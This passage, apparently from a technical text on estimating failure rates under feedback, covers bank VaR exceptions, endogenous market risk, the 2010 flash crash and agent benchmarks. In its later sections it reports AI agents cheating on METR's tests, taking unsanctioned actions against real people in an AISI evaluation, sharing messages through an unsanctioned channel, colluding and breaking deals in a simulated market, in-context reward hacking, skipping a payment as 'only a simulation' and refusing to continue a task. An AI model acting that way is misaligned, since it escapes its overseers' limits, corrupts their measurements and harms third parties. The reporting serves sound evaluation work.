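Deutsche Bank blamed most of its 2008 exceptions on extreme market events and said its model was still appropriate "under normal market conditions". That makes the stated 1% failure rate conditional on normal markets, and markets were not normal in 2008, when the forecast mattered most.

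*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined daily figures from five large US banks, starting in the early 2000s for most of them. Over the whole period, the share of days on which losses exceeded VaR was not significantly different from 1% at four of the five. But almost all of these exceptions came after June 2007, when the rate was 2.7% to 4% at three of the banks and 5% and 10% at the other two. A bank with no exceptions in 1,000 calm days and exceptions on 4% of 300 crisis days would have an overall rate of 0.9%, which is close to 1% even though the rate was far from 1% in both periods. The version published in 2017 found that the banks' forecasts were too cautious again after the crisis.

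Exceptions still come in clusters. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) used data from individual trading desks and found that exceptions in the past ten business days predict further ones, more strongly during the crisis. If each day had an independent 1% chance of an exception, past exceptions would not predict later ones.

A rise in exceptions doesn't always mean that risk models are failing. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that about three dozen US banks together had at most seven exceptions a quarter for a year and a half, then 10 to 30 a quarter between late 2021 and early 2023. Three dozen accurate models would produce about 22 a quarter, so the later counts are close to the stated rate and the earlier ones show how cautious the models had been. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, BNP Paribas and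 Deutsche Bank had two exceptions each, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. Deutsche Bank's 250-day total rose to four, which is still in the green zone.

### Bad models or an unusual market

The nine US banks had an average of 6.3 exceptions each in the first quarter of 2020, about ten times the expected number. To find out whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues tested several standard models on a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best were GARCH models, which raise their forecast of volatility (how much prices vary from day to day) soon after a large price move, and even those had six exceptions. Abboud and colleagues concluded that market conditions were mainly responsible.

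They also found that the GARCH model's response to a recent shock grew from 0.29 to 0.39 during March, which they interpreted as a change in the market's structure. This evidence is weak because the two estimates have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.11, so the difference could be noise.

Without intervention, the exceptions would have raised the banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion. US regulators first capped the multipliers at their December 2019 level, then excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March. This was a reasonable way to decide whether to penalise a bank for a bad model. But the corrected record is a flawed estimate of how often losses exceed VaR because it omits the worst three weeks, just as the logs in the scheduler example include only surviving runs.

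The 2007 exceptions also had causes that don't require any feedback from banks' trades to prices. Jorion reports that UBS had treated top-rated slices of pooled mortgages as if they were top-rated corporate bonds, which behave differently when house prices fall. He shows that, from the middle of 2007, a volatility forecast averaged over the past year, typical of bank models at the time, lagged behind a faster one.

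### Endogenous risk

The feedback explanation comes from a group of economists who argue that the people measuring risk in financial markets partly create it. Danielsson and Shin's essay *Endogenous Risk* (2003) compares this effect to the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians all adjusted their steps to the swaying in the same way, which made the bridge sway more. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand later defined endogenous risk as the risk and volatility that the financial system adds to what would be there anyway.

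Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe a spiral in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*. When prices fall, measured risk rises. Firms close to their risk limits then cut their holdings, which pushes prices down for everyone else and raises measured risk again.

A small example shows how this produces clustered exceptions. Ten firms each hold €3 billion of the same shares and have a VaR limit of €70 million. Daily volatility is 1%, so each firm's 99% VaR is about 2.33% of its holding, which puts it at the limit. Every evening, each firm updates its variance estimate to 0.94 times the old variance plus 0.06 times the square of that day's price change. Jorion uses the same formula for his faster forecast. Suppose bad news lowers the price by 3%, and every €1 billion of sales after that lowers it by another 1%.

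| Day | VaR (% of holding) | Sales by the ten firms | Fall in price | Exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | none | 3.0% (news) | yes |
| 2 | 2.8% | €4.4 billion | 4.4% | yes |
| 3 | 3.7% | €4.9 billion | 4.9% | yes |
| 4 | 4.6% | €2.5 billion | 2.5% | no |

The price ends up 14% lower, though the news alone lowered it by only 3%. Every firm has three exceptions in three days, and the firms caused two of them by selling to stay within their limits. If each €1 billion of sales lowered the price by 0.5% instead, the total fall would be 5.6%, with one exception. So the failure rate of the VaR model depends on how many other firms hold the same shares and how easily the market absorbs sales, neither of which the model measures.

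*Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (Zigrand, Shin and Danielsson, 2010) solves a model of this kind exactly. In equilibrium, risk is a fixed point of the function that turns perceived risk into actual risk, just as a performatively stable model is a fixed point of retraining. Returns become correlated even when the outside shocks are independent. For example, a firm at its risk limit that loses money on oil may also sell bonds, so bond prices fall because of news about oil. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2002) simulates a general-equilibrium model and finds lower prices, less liquidity and more volatility when traders have risk limits than when they don't. The differences were largest in a crisis.

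All of this is theory and simulation. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that the effect was strong in 2007–2008, because the banks' VaR figures took months to respond to the crisis. Slow estimates would weaken the effect in the example too. If the ten firms averaged their variance equally over the past 250 days, the 3% fall would raise estimated volatility only from 1% to about 1.016%. The 3% drop in the value of their holdings would more than offset this rise, so no firm would have to sell, and the price would stop falling.

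A slow model keeps the firm from selling into a falling market but forecasts badly in a crisis. GARCH models fitted to the five banks' own trading results had fewer exceptions in the crisis than the banks' models, and those exceptions showed little clustering. But O'Brien and Szerszen tested the GARCH forecasts against trading that took place under the slow models. If all the banks had set their limits with the faster GARCH models, they would have sold sooner, and the trading results used in the test might have been different.

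Capital rules add a second loop, because exceptions raise a bank's capital requirement just after it has lost money. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had six exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, which raised its multiplier from 3 to 3.5. Its capital charge for market risk rose by 57%, according to *Six VAR breaches at ABN Amro in Q1*, but the multiplier explains only 17 percentage points of that if the rest of the calculation is unchanged. At the end of 2008, Swiss rules on exceptions beyond the tenth added CHF 18 billion, or 7%, to the assets against which Credit Suisse had to hold capital, according to its *Form 6-K* (2009). Abboud and colleagues write that regulators granted the relief in 2020 partly because they feared such increases would make banks withdraw from trading and lending.

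### Trades that trigger trades

VaR exceptions are too rare to measure feedback directly, so some researchers turned to individual trades and price changes, of which there are thousands a day. They use the Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_i)

Here μ is the base rate of events with outside causes, the sum runs over all earlier events at times t_i, and φ describes how an event's influence fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of events that each event directly triggers.

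If a stationary average rate Λ exists, it consists of the outside events plus those triggered by earlier events, so Λ = μ + nΛ and

Λ = μ / (1 − n)

The rate is 2μ when n is 0.5 and 10μ when n is 0.9. When n is 1 or more, each event triggers at least one more on average while new outside events keep arriving, so no stationary rate exists. For the support assistant whose failures brought customers back with follow-up questions, n was 0.5, so its total failure rate was twice its rate from new questions alone.

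When n is near 1, a small error in it matters because the long-run rate doubles between n = 0.90 and n = 0.95. Clustering also makes the rate hard to measure. Over long periods, the variance of the number of events is 1/(1 − n)² times what it would be if events were independent, so at n = 0.9 a tester needs about 100 times as much data for the same precision.

*Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) fitted the model to price changes from 1998 to 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It estimated that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 on. These estimates suggest that most price changes by the end of the period were reactions to earlier ones, and that the market had moved closer to instability as trading became automated.

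Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, studied the same contract and found n close to 1 in every year from 1998 to 2011. The two studies differ mainly in how long an event's influence lasts in their models. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that it decays exponentially, which leaves out slow effects. Hardiman and colleagues found that it decays as a power of time, with traces lasting for days. They concluded that the market had always been near the critical point, and that automation had changed the speed of reactions but not their total size.

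Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent Criticality and Calibration Issues in the Hawkes Self-Excited Point Process Model* (2015) that changes in background activity can produce a high estimate of n. They fitted the model to artificial events that did not trigger one another but whose base rate switched between levels, and the estimates of n were near 1.

The bias is easy to reproduce by hand with a shortcut that Hardiman and Bouchaud published in 2014, which estimates n as 1 minus the square root of the ratio of the mean count to its variance. Suppose that price changes arrive independently, at 100 an hour in quiet hours and 300 an hour in busy ones, with equal numbers of each. The hourly count has a mean of 200 and a variance of 10,200, which gives an n of 0.86, although the true value is 0. Real markets are busier at the open and the close and after economic announcements, so the objection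 is serious. However, a model that lets the base rate vary freely can absorb real feedback into the base rate and give an n that is too low. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) allowed the base rate to vary and rejected the claim that the market is critical.

The dispute matters for a failure rate because a market with n at 0.7 has a stationary rate of events about 3.3 times the base rate, while a market with n at 1 has no stationary rate. Fifteen years of trades in one of the world's busiest contracts haven't settled which value is right.

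### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares by statistical rules lost large amounts. Many of them were market-neutral, buying some shares and betting against others so that market-wide rises and falls would cancel out. The funds' trades were private, so Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type using historical prices. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best.

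The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. For funds that borrowed to trade several times their capital, these percentages would have been multiplied. Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps after a demand for collateral. The sale moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds' loss limits then forced them to sell too. The rebound on Friday fits this account, because price changes caused by real news would not be expected to reverse.

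They put this forward as a hypothesis, because nobody outside the funds could see who sold first. If it's right, a fund's own history was a poor guide to its risk. A strategy tested on data from before 2007 had been tested on few days when competitors were rushing to sell the same shares, and its risk depended on how many funds had adopted it since.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The evidence on the flash crash is better, because regulators had records of individual trades. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission set out the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous, a large investor started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.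 It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the same investor more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold little overnight, bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, while adding only about 200 to their net holdings. The selling program took trading volume as its input, so it responded to the extra volume by selling faster, even though its own sales had helped to create that volume.

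In a simplified version of this loop, if each contract the program sells changes hands v times within the next minute, the program sells another 0.09v contracts in response. This branching ratio is harmless at v = 3, but once v exceeds about 11, each contract sold leads the program to sell more than one additional contract.

By 2:45 p.m., orders to buy the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their value at 2:40, some at a cent or less and others at $100,000.

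CME, the company that runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of the day's volume in the E-mini. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared 6 May with the three days before and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Their programs behaved normally during an abnormal event, so testing each one on the earlier days would have shown the same behaviour as on 6 May. The difference lay in what others in the market were doing.

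### Machine-learning traders

The programs of 2007 and 2010 followed rules that people had written. Programs that learn their own rules raise two further concerns. They may learn to cooperate against other investors, and they may all react in the same way. Most of the evidence that they may learn to cooperate comes from simulations.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built an artificial market in which several well-informed traders learn by Q-learning, which sometimes led to cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' game. The traders could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would and earned higher profits. This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, they learned to punish any trader that traded more aggressively. When there was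 a lot, they gave up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses, and because they shared this bias, they all traded cautiously. As a result, prices reflected the traders' information less well.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language models written strategies and let them trade with one another in a simulated market. The models followed their instructions whether or not doing so made money, and Lopez-Lira warns that many models given similar prompts could trade in the same direction. The simulation does not show how often this would happen in a real market, where traders differ in data, speed and capital, and where people can switch off a losing program.

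There is less evidence from markets. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, against less than once a year for typical actively managed share funds, and that their trading rose sharply in March 2020. That is consistent with many programs selling at once, but it could also come from the strategies such funds choose. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), described two dangers without estimating how likely they are. Firms that rely on similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. A trading model might also learn to cause market stress because it profits from it, much as Krueger and colleagues' programs learned to change their own task.

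Supervisors would have trouble seeing the first danger in the exception counts, because they test each bank separately. Each of ten banks would have about 2.5 exceptions a year whether the banks used unrelated models or shared the same model and holdings. If they shared them, though, all ten would have their exceptions on the same days and would need to sell the same assets.

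## Agents that alter their own surroundings

A trading program affects its surroundings mainly through prices, but an agent that works on one task for hours may take hundreds of different actions, any of which can change what it has to deal with next. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had language models run a simulated software company for 500 days. Every model began with $1 million, no customers and the same market. In their best runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the simulation and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still had a small customer base in the final week. A tester comparing how well the three models handled customer complaints on day 450 of those runs would have had complaints only from Fable 5's customers, because the other two models had no customers by then.

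### Demands that the agent picks and demands that it makes

An agent's choices can determine which tasks it faces. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models ran a simulated start-up for a year, choosing contracts from a marketplace. When an agent accepted a task from certain clients, the simulation increased the workload so much that the agent was almost certain to miss the deadline. These clients issued 32% of the tasks on offer, but they accounted for more than 32% of the tasks that half of the models accepted. Failure to spot these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

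If an agent fails on 95% of trap tasks and 10% of honest ones, its overall failure rate is 14% when traps make up 5% of the tasks it accepts and 53% when they make up half. A tester who has measured the two rates separately can correct for the agent's choice of tasks, as with the support assistant's follow-up questions.

The correction gets harder when the agent's record changes the tasks. In YC-Bench, each success with a client builds trust, which can cut the work in that client's later tasks by up to half, so a task from a client who trusts the agent is a different type of demand from a task from a new client. The tester can still add these types to the list if some test runs got far enough to include them.

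Reweighting cannot correct for demands that the test never contained, such as the runaway prices that the booksellers' programs reached. Agents routinely create such demands. Chen and colleagues gave their models 34 tools and let them write programs that combined the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one that estimated which customers would cancel and used the estimates to forecast cash. A mistake in that program could have led to bad decisions in later weeks, but a test of the original 34 tools could not have included the program because the agent had not yet written it.

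### How one error leads to others

Researchers ran into this problem early in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy a teacher. Suppose a program learns to steer from records of a human driver and makes the wrong choice in 0.1% of the situations the driver encounters. A good driver is seldom at the edge of the road, so the records contain few examples of how to recover from there. After one error, the program may be in a situation it has never seen, where further errors are more likely.

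Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that when a program learns by imitating a teacher, its expected number of errors can grow with the square of the task's length, because an error can lead it into unfamiliar situations. If the program's error rate is ε on the teacher's situations and the task has T steps, the expected number of errors can be as high as T²ε, compared with Tε if the program stayed in familiar situations. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, that is up to 10 errors instead of 0.1.

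ε is an average over the whole drive, so in the worst case all of the errors included in it fall on the first step, where the program goes wrong in 10% of drives. If it never recovers, each of those drives contains 100 errors, and the average over all drives is 10 errors. If the first error is instead equally likely at every step and the program still never recovers, the average is about 5.

In all of these cases, however, at most about one drive in ten contains an error. Until its first error, the program encounters the kinds of situations the teacher did, so its measured error rate applies. Compounding errors make the failed drives worse but not more frequent, so the feedback affects a failure rate per drive less than a failure rate per step.

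Ross and Bagnell proposed handing control from the teacher to the program gradually, so that training includes situations the program itself reaches. Later methods let the program act, ask the teacher what it should have done in each situation, and add the answers to the training data. The expected number of errors then grows roughly in proportion to T, as long as the program can recover from its errors. If each recovery takes at most three steps, the expected number in the example is at most 0.3, where ε now stands for the error rate in situations the program itself produces. But these methods need a teacher who can say what to do in any situation, and an environment where the program can make mistakes during training without lasting damage.

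Errors don't have to compound badly under plain copying either. If training keeps the probability that the agent departs from the teacher's driving at any point in a drive below δ, the expected number of errors over T steps is at most δT, whatever happens after the departure. The T² result therefore shows how badly errors can compound under a given per-step error rate, and experiments are needed to measure how often real agents recover.

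### Months in a simulated business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model had five runs. In each run it started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. A human who tried the task once ended with $844.

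Many failed runs began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived and got an error message. A person could have waited until later in the day, but the agents took increasingly strange steps to fix a problem that did not exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, treated the next $2 fee as theft and wrote to the FBI about it. It then spent hundreds of messages refusing to continue.

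A plausible explanation for these breakdowns is that each strange message became part of the input for the next one, as in the example of the assistant that read its own mistaken note. A full memory does not explain them. Agents were shown only the most recent part of their history, and the day that limit took effect had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped. Agents with a larger memory did worse.

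The agents rarely recovered once they had derailed. One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash did, when the model reread a delivery email more than 800 messages after declaring that the business had failed. Five runs per model are too few to estimate how often agents recover.

Newer models can keep a simulated business going for much longer than these, but their results still vary greatly from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Nine models went bankrupt in some runs but not others. The table shows the three models whose best runs ended with more than the initial $1 million, and one that never went bankrupt. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the chance of bankruptcy, calculated from three independent runs.

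| Model | Bankrupt runs | Cash after best run | Days survived (average ± standard deviation) | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | 462 ± 54 | 1% to 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | 294 ± 146 | 9% to 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million | 378 ± 173 | 1% to 91% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.4 million | 500 ± 0 | 0% to 71% |

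GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million is accurate for one run, but its other two runs both ended at around day 190, so the figure is a poor guide to what to expect from hiring it once. A simple fixed-rule program, which Chen and colleagues picked by searching over many settings, ended with $15.8 million.

All three runs of each model used the same random seed, so the simulator's chance events were largely the same each time. The differences between runs must have come mostly from the model's own choices and the simulated market's reactions to them. The intervals in the table therefore leave out the variation in market conditions that a real company would face.

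One of those reactions is a direct feedback loop. The simulated competitor raises customers' expectations partly on a fixed schedule and partly in response to the agent. Each response raises them by 20% to 50% of the total improvement the agent has made to its product, so faster improvement makes customers more demanding. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for the model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

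Chen and colleagues also found that the software around a model affects its performance. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, than in the simple program they had written for the benchmark. Both took far fewer actions per simulated day. A failure rate for an agent thus applies to the model together with the program that feeds it information and carries out its actions.

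Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the vending test that covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Its headline score is an average over five runs, so it doesn't show how much the runs varied. In a variant with competition, three models ran rival machines on the same street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. Each agent's sales depended on the other two agents' prices, so replacing one rival could change the results of an unchanged agent.

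It is also unclear how well simulation results carry over to real use. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, states in slides from a talk that models behave differently in simulation (AI Engineer, 2026). In one example, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Andon Labs suggests making simulations more realistic or testing agents in the real world.

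### Models that read their own output

A language model can also alter its later inputs without any business, market or tools. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models paraphrased a human-written text, then repeatedly paraphrased their own output, for 15 rounds in total. The models settled into short cycles, in which they kept returning to a few versions of the text rather than drifting ever further from the original. The cycles appeared across different models, text lengths and prompts, and switching the prompt or the model partway through had little effect on them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports recurring states in conversations as well.

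A process in which an agent alters its own inputs may not be ergodic, meaning that its long-run failure rate can depend on where it starts. Suppose a model that keeps rewriting a contract clause ends up alternating between two versions, one of which wrongly omits an exception. Its long-run failure rate on that clause is 50%. On another clause, it might alternate between two correct versions, and its long-run failure rate would be 0%. Fifteen rounds on the first clause provide far fewer than 15 independent results, because most of them repeat the same two texts.

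The loop can also run through other people's reactions. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that posts on Twitter to attract engagement and reads its earlier posts before writing the next. The agent makes its posts more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. If 1% of its first posts were offensive and that share grew by 30% with each round, about 14% would be offensive after ten rounds. A test that always started from an empty history would still measure 1%.

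### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some agents had gone beyond their task during a cybersecurity evaluation. The *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Ten in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent.

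This is a failure rate per run of one cybersecurity challenge, for the mix of models that AISI tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the ten runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs), 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35) and 0% for the other five models together (0 of 44). A different mix would have given a different overall rate even if each model had behaved the same way.

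The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it often does to find out what a model is capable of. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to go out of bounds, although some did so even when they had what they needed. If half of the runs had faulty instructions and a rate of 14%, and the other half had a rate of 2%, the overall rate would still be 8%, but someone who always gave correct instructions would see 2%.

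Changing an agent's permissions changes which actions it can take. An agent without internet access cannot take most of the actions that AISI counted, so its rate for them would be close to zero. An agent with access to a company's email or payment system could do things that were impossible in any of the 122 runs, and the 8% is no evidence of how often it would do them. AISI writes that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. It is also tightening its controls on internet access, so its later tests will run under different conditions.

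The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. On a larger scale, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message exchange that month, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of work by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Agents that share messages may succeed or fail together, so 1,200 such runs could provide much less information about a failure rate than 1,200 independent ones.

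### When the agent can affect its own score

Counting failures requires a reliable way to recognise them, which an agent can undermine by acting on the test itself. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It is not how long the agent can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

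METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
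|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The failure rate depends on which treatment the tester uses. Suppose an agent solves four of ten long tasks properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its failure rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester leaves out the cheated tasks, and 20% if cheating counts as success.

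Leaving out the tasks on which an agent cheated makes the sample depend on the agent's behaviour. If the agent cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, the remaining ones are easier than average. In METR's case, the omission left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is one reason the middle interval is so wide. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate might change with a new prompt even if the scoring rule is fixed.

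### Agents that never stop exploring

The agents discussed so far damaged their prospects by mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will ruin itself because it learns so thoroughly. Their agent has one endless run without resets and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. This requirement is modest in one way, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

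The theorem also assumes that the real environment offers no way to keep reward close to the maximum forever. Under these assumptions, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 cause it, undergo it or lose access to it. Losing access means that, from some time on, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity that would give it a fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

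The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only ten times, although the situation in which it could try the plan keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one up to the eleventh trial and then gives the maximum reward for ever. A computer could calculate this environment's probabilities, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too.
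3. Without an eleventh trial, the agent has the same experience in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second one it would pass up the maximum reward again and again, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
4. The agent must therefore try every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If some plan has at least a chance ε of destroying it each time, the chance of surviving n trials is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero.

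With ε at 0.001, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 trials and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. But the theorem doesn't limit how far apart the trials are, so it doesn't imply any failure rate per step. Suppose a plan destroys the agent 10% of the time and the agent tries it at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million steps, the agent has had seven trials and a 48% chance of surviving them all. That chance doesn't fall below 10% until step 10²¹. The failure rate per step approaches zero, yet the agent is certain to fail eventually, however long it has operated safely.

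*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs a theoretical agent of this kind that looks only a limited distance ahead. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for agents that are optimal only on average over time. They note that these results apply to every known asymptotically optimal agent, even where near-maximal reward is available.

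A designer can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can always take a reward of 0.5 or try an alternative that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step and gives nothing before then. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alternative never giving a reward. If it tries the alternative at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the alternative will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a better reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its caution reasonable.

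They also propose an agent that explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it asks for help less and less often. Much of the risk therefore shifts to the mentor, whom the designers have to trust not to cause a disaster. The guarantee concerns reward, so it doesn't give the probability of a disaster.

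The theorem covers only agents that are optimal in every computable environment, a property no business needs. It has a narrower relevance to failure rates, because Cohen and colleagues, like Moldovan and Abbeel, object to the common assumption that every mistake is recoverable. They argue that methods relying on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false.

### Short tasks, resets and narrow permissions

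Most of these difficulties arise when an agent runs for a long time in an environment that keeps the effects of its past actions. A company could instead give the agent short tasks, start each one in a fresh copy of the environment and permit only a few kinds of action. Any feedback would then stay within a single task, and each task would count as one demand, as a whole conversation did for Zhao. The standard arithmetic would apply, so 299 tasks without a failure would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the agent fails on less than 1% of such tasks.

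Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a pass rate of 40% on a fixed set of 30 programming tasks, with a confidence interval of 24% to 56%. The interval is wide because there are only 30 tasks, and more tasks would narrow it. The failure rate of about 60% is an estimate of how often the model would fail on work that resembles those tasks and starts from a similar state.

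A reset between runs has to cover everything the agent can change. AISI could wipe the isolated virtual machines its agents ran in, but whatever the agents had put on the public internet stayed there. The same can happen in ordinary work. Suppose a coding agent starts every task with an empty memory in a fresh container, but the company merges each finished change into its shared code. If the agent fails on 2% of tasks at first, and each merged change tangles the code enough to add 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, then after 1,000 changes it fails on 12%. A test that always started from the original code would still give 2%.

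A permission that looks narrow can also allow uses beyond its purpose. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools for their task, and did not expect them to use it on real people. To decide whether a measured failure rate still applies, a tester therefore has to list what each permission makes possible, including uses nobody intended.

A failure rate for short tasks doesn't apply to long ones either. When Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested ended with more cash than it started with, although three had done so in at least one 500-day run. Extrapolating from the short runs would have underestimated those three. In other settings, short tests would overestimate reliability, as with the pumps whose valves wore out only after the test had ended.

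A tester can reset even a 500-day simulation and count it as one demand, so the length of a run isn't the main obstacle. Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model usage fees, so 299 such runs would cost about $79,000, which a company might well pay. If none ended in bankruptcy, which seems unlikely for a model that failed once in three, the company could claim a bankruptcy rate below 1% in that simulated market. The claim would still depend on the simulation's rule that the competitor matches 20% to 50% of the agent's improvements, and nobody has measured whether real competitors would respond that way.

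## Bounds that hold when conditions may change

A company that doesn't know how real competitors would respond can still make a claim based on its simulated tests if it can bound how much the real market differs from the simulated one. The claim is weaker than a tested failure rate, and how much weaker depends on the kind of bound.

### Limits on the system's influence

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The system fails" is one such event. If deployment moves the operational profile by at most δ in total variation, then the probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises by at most δ:

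PFD in use ≤ PFD in testing + δ

An engineer may instead be able to show that no demand becomes more than R times as likely in use as it was in testing. The PFD is the sum of P(x)F(x) over all demands, so if no P(x) grows more than R-fold, neither does the sum:

PFD in use ≤ R × PFD in testing

| PFD in testing | Highest PFD in use if δ = 0.01 | Highest PFD in use if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |
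| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
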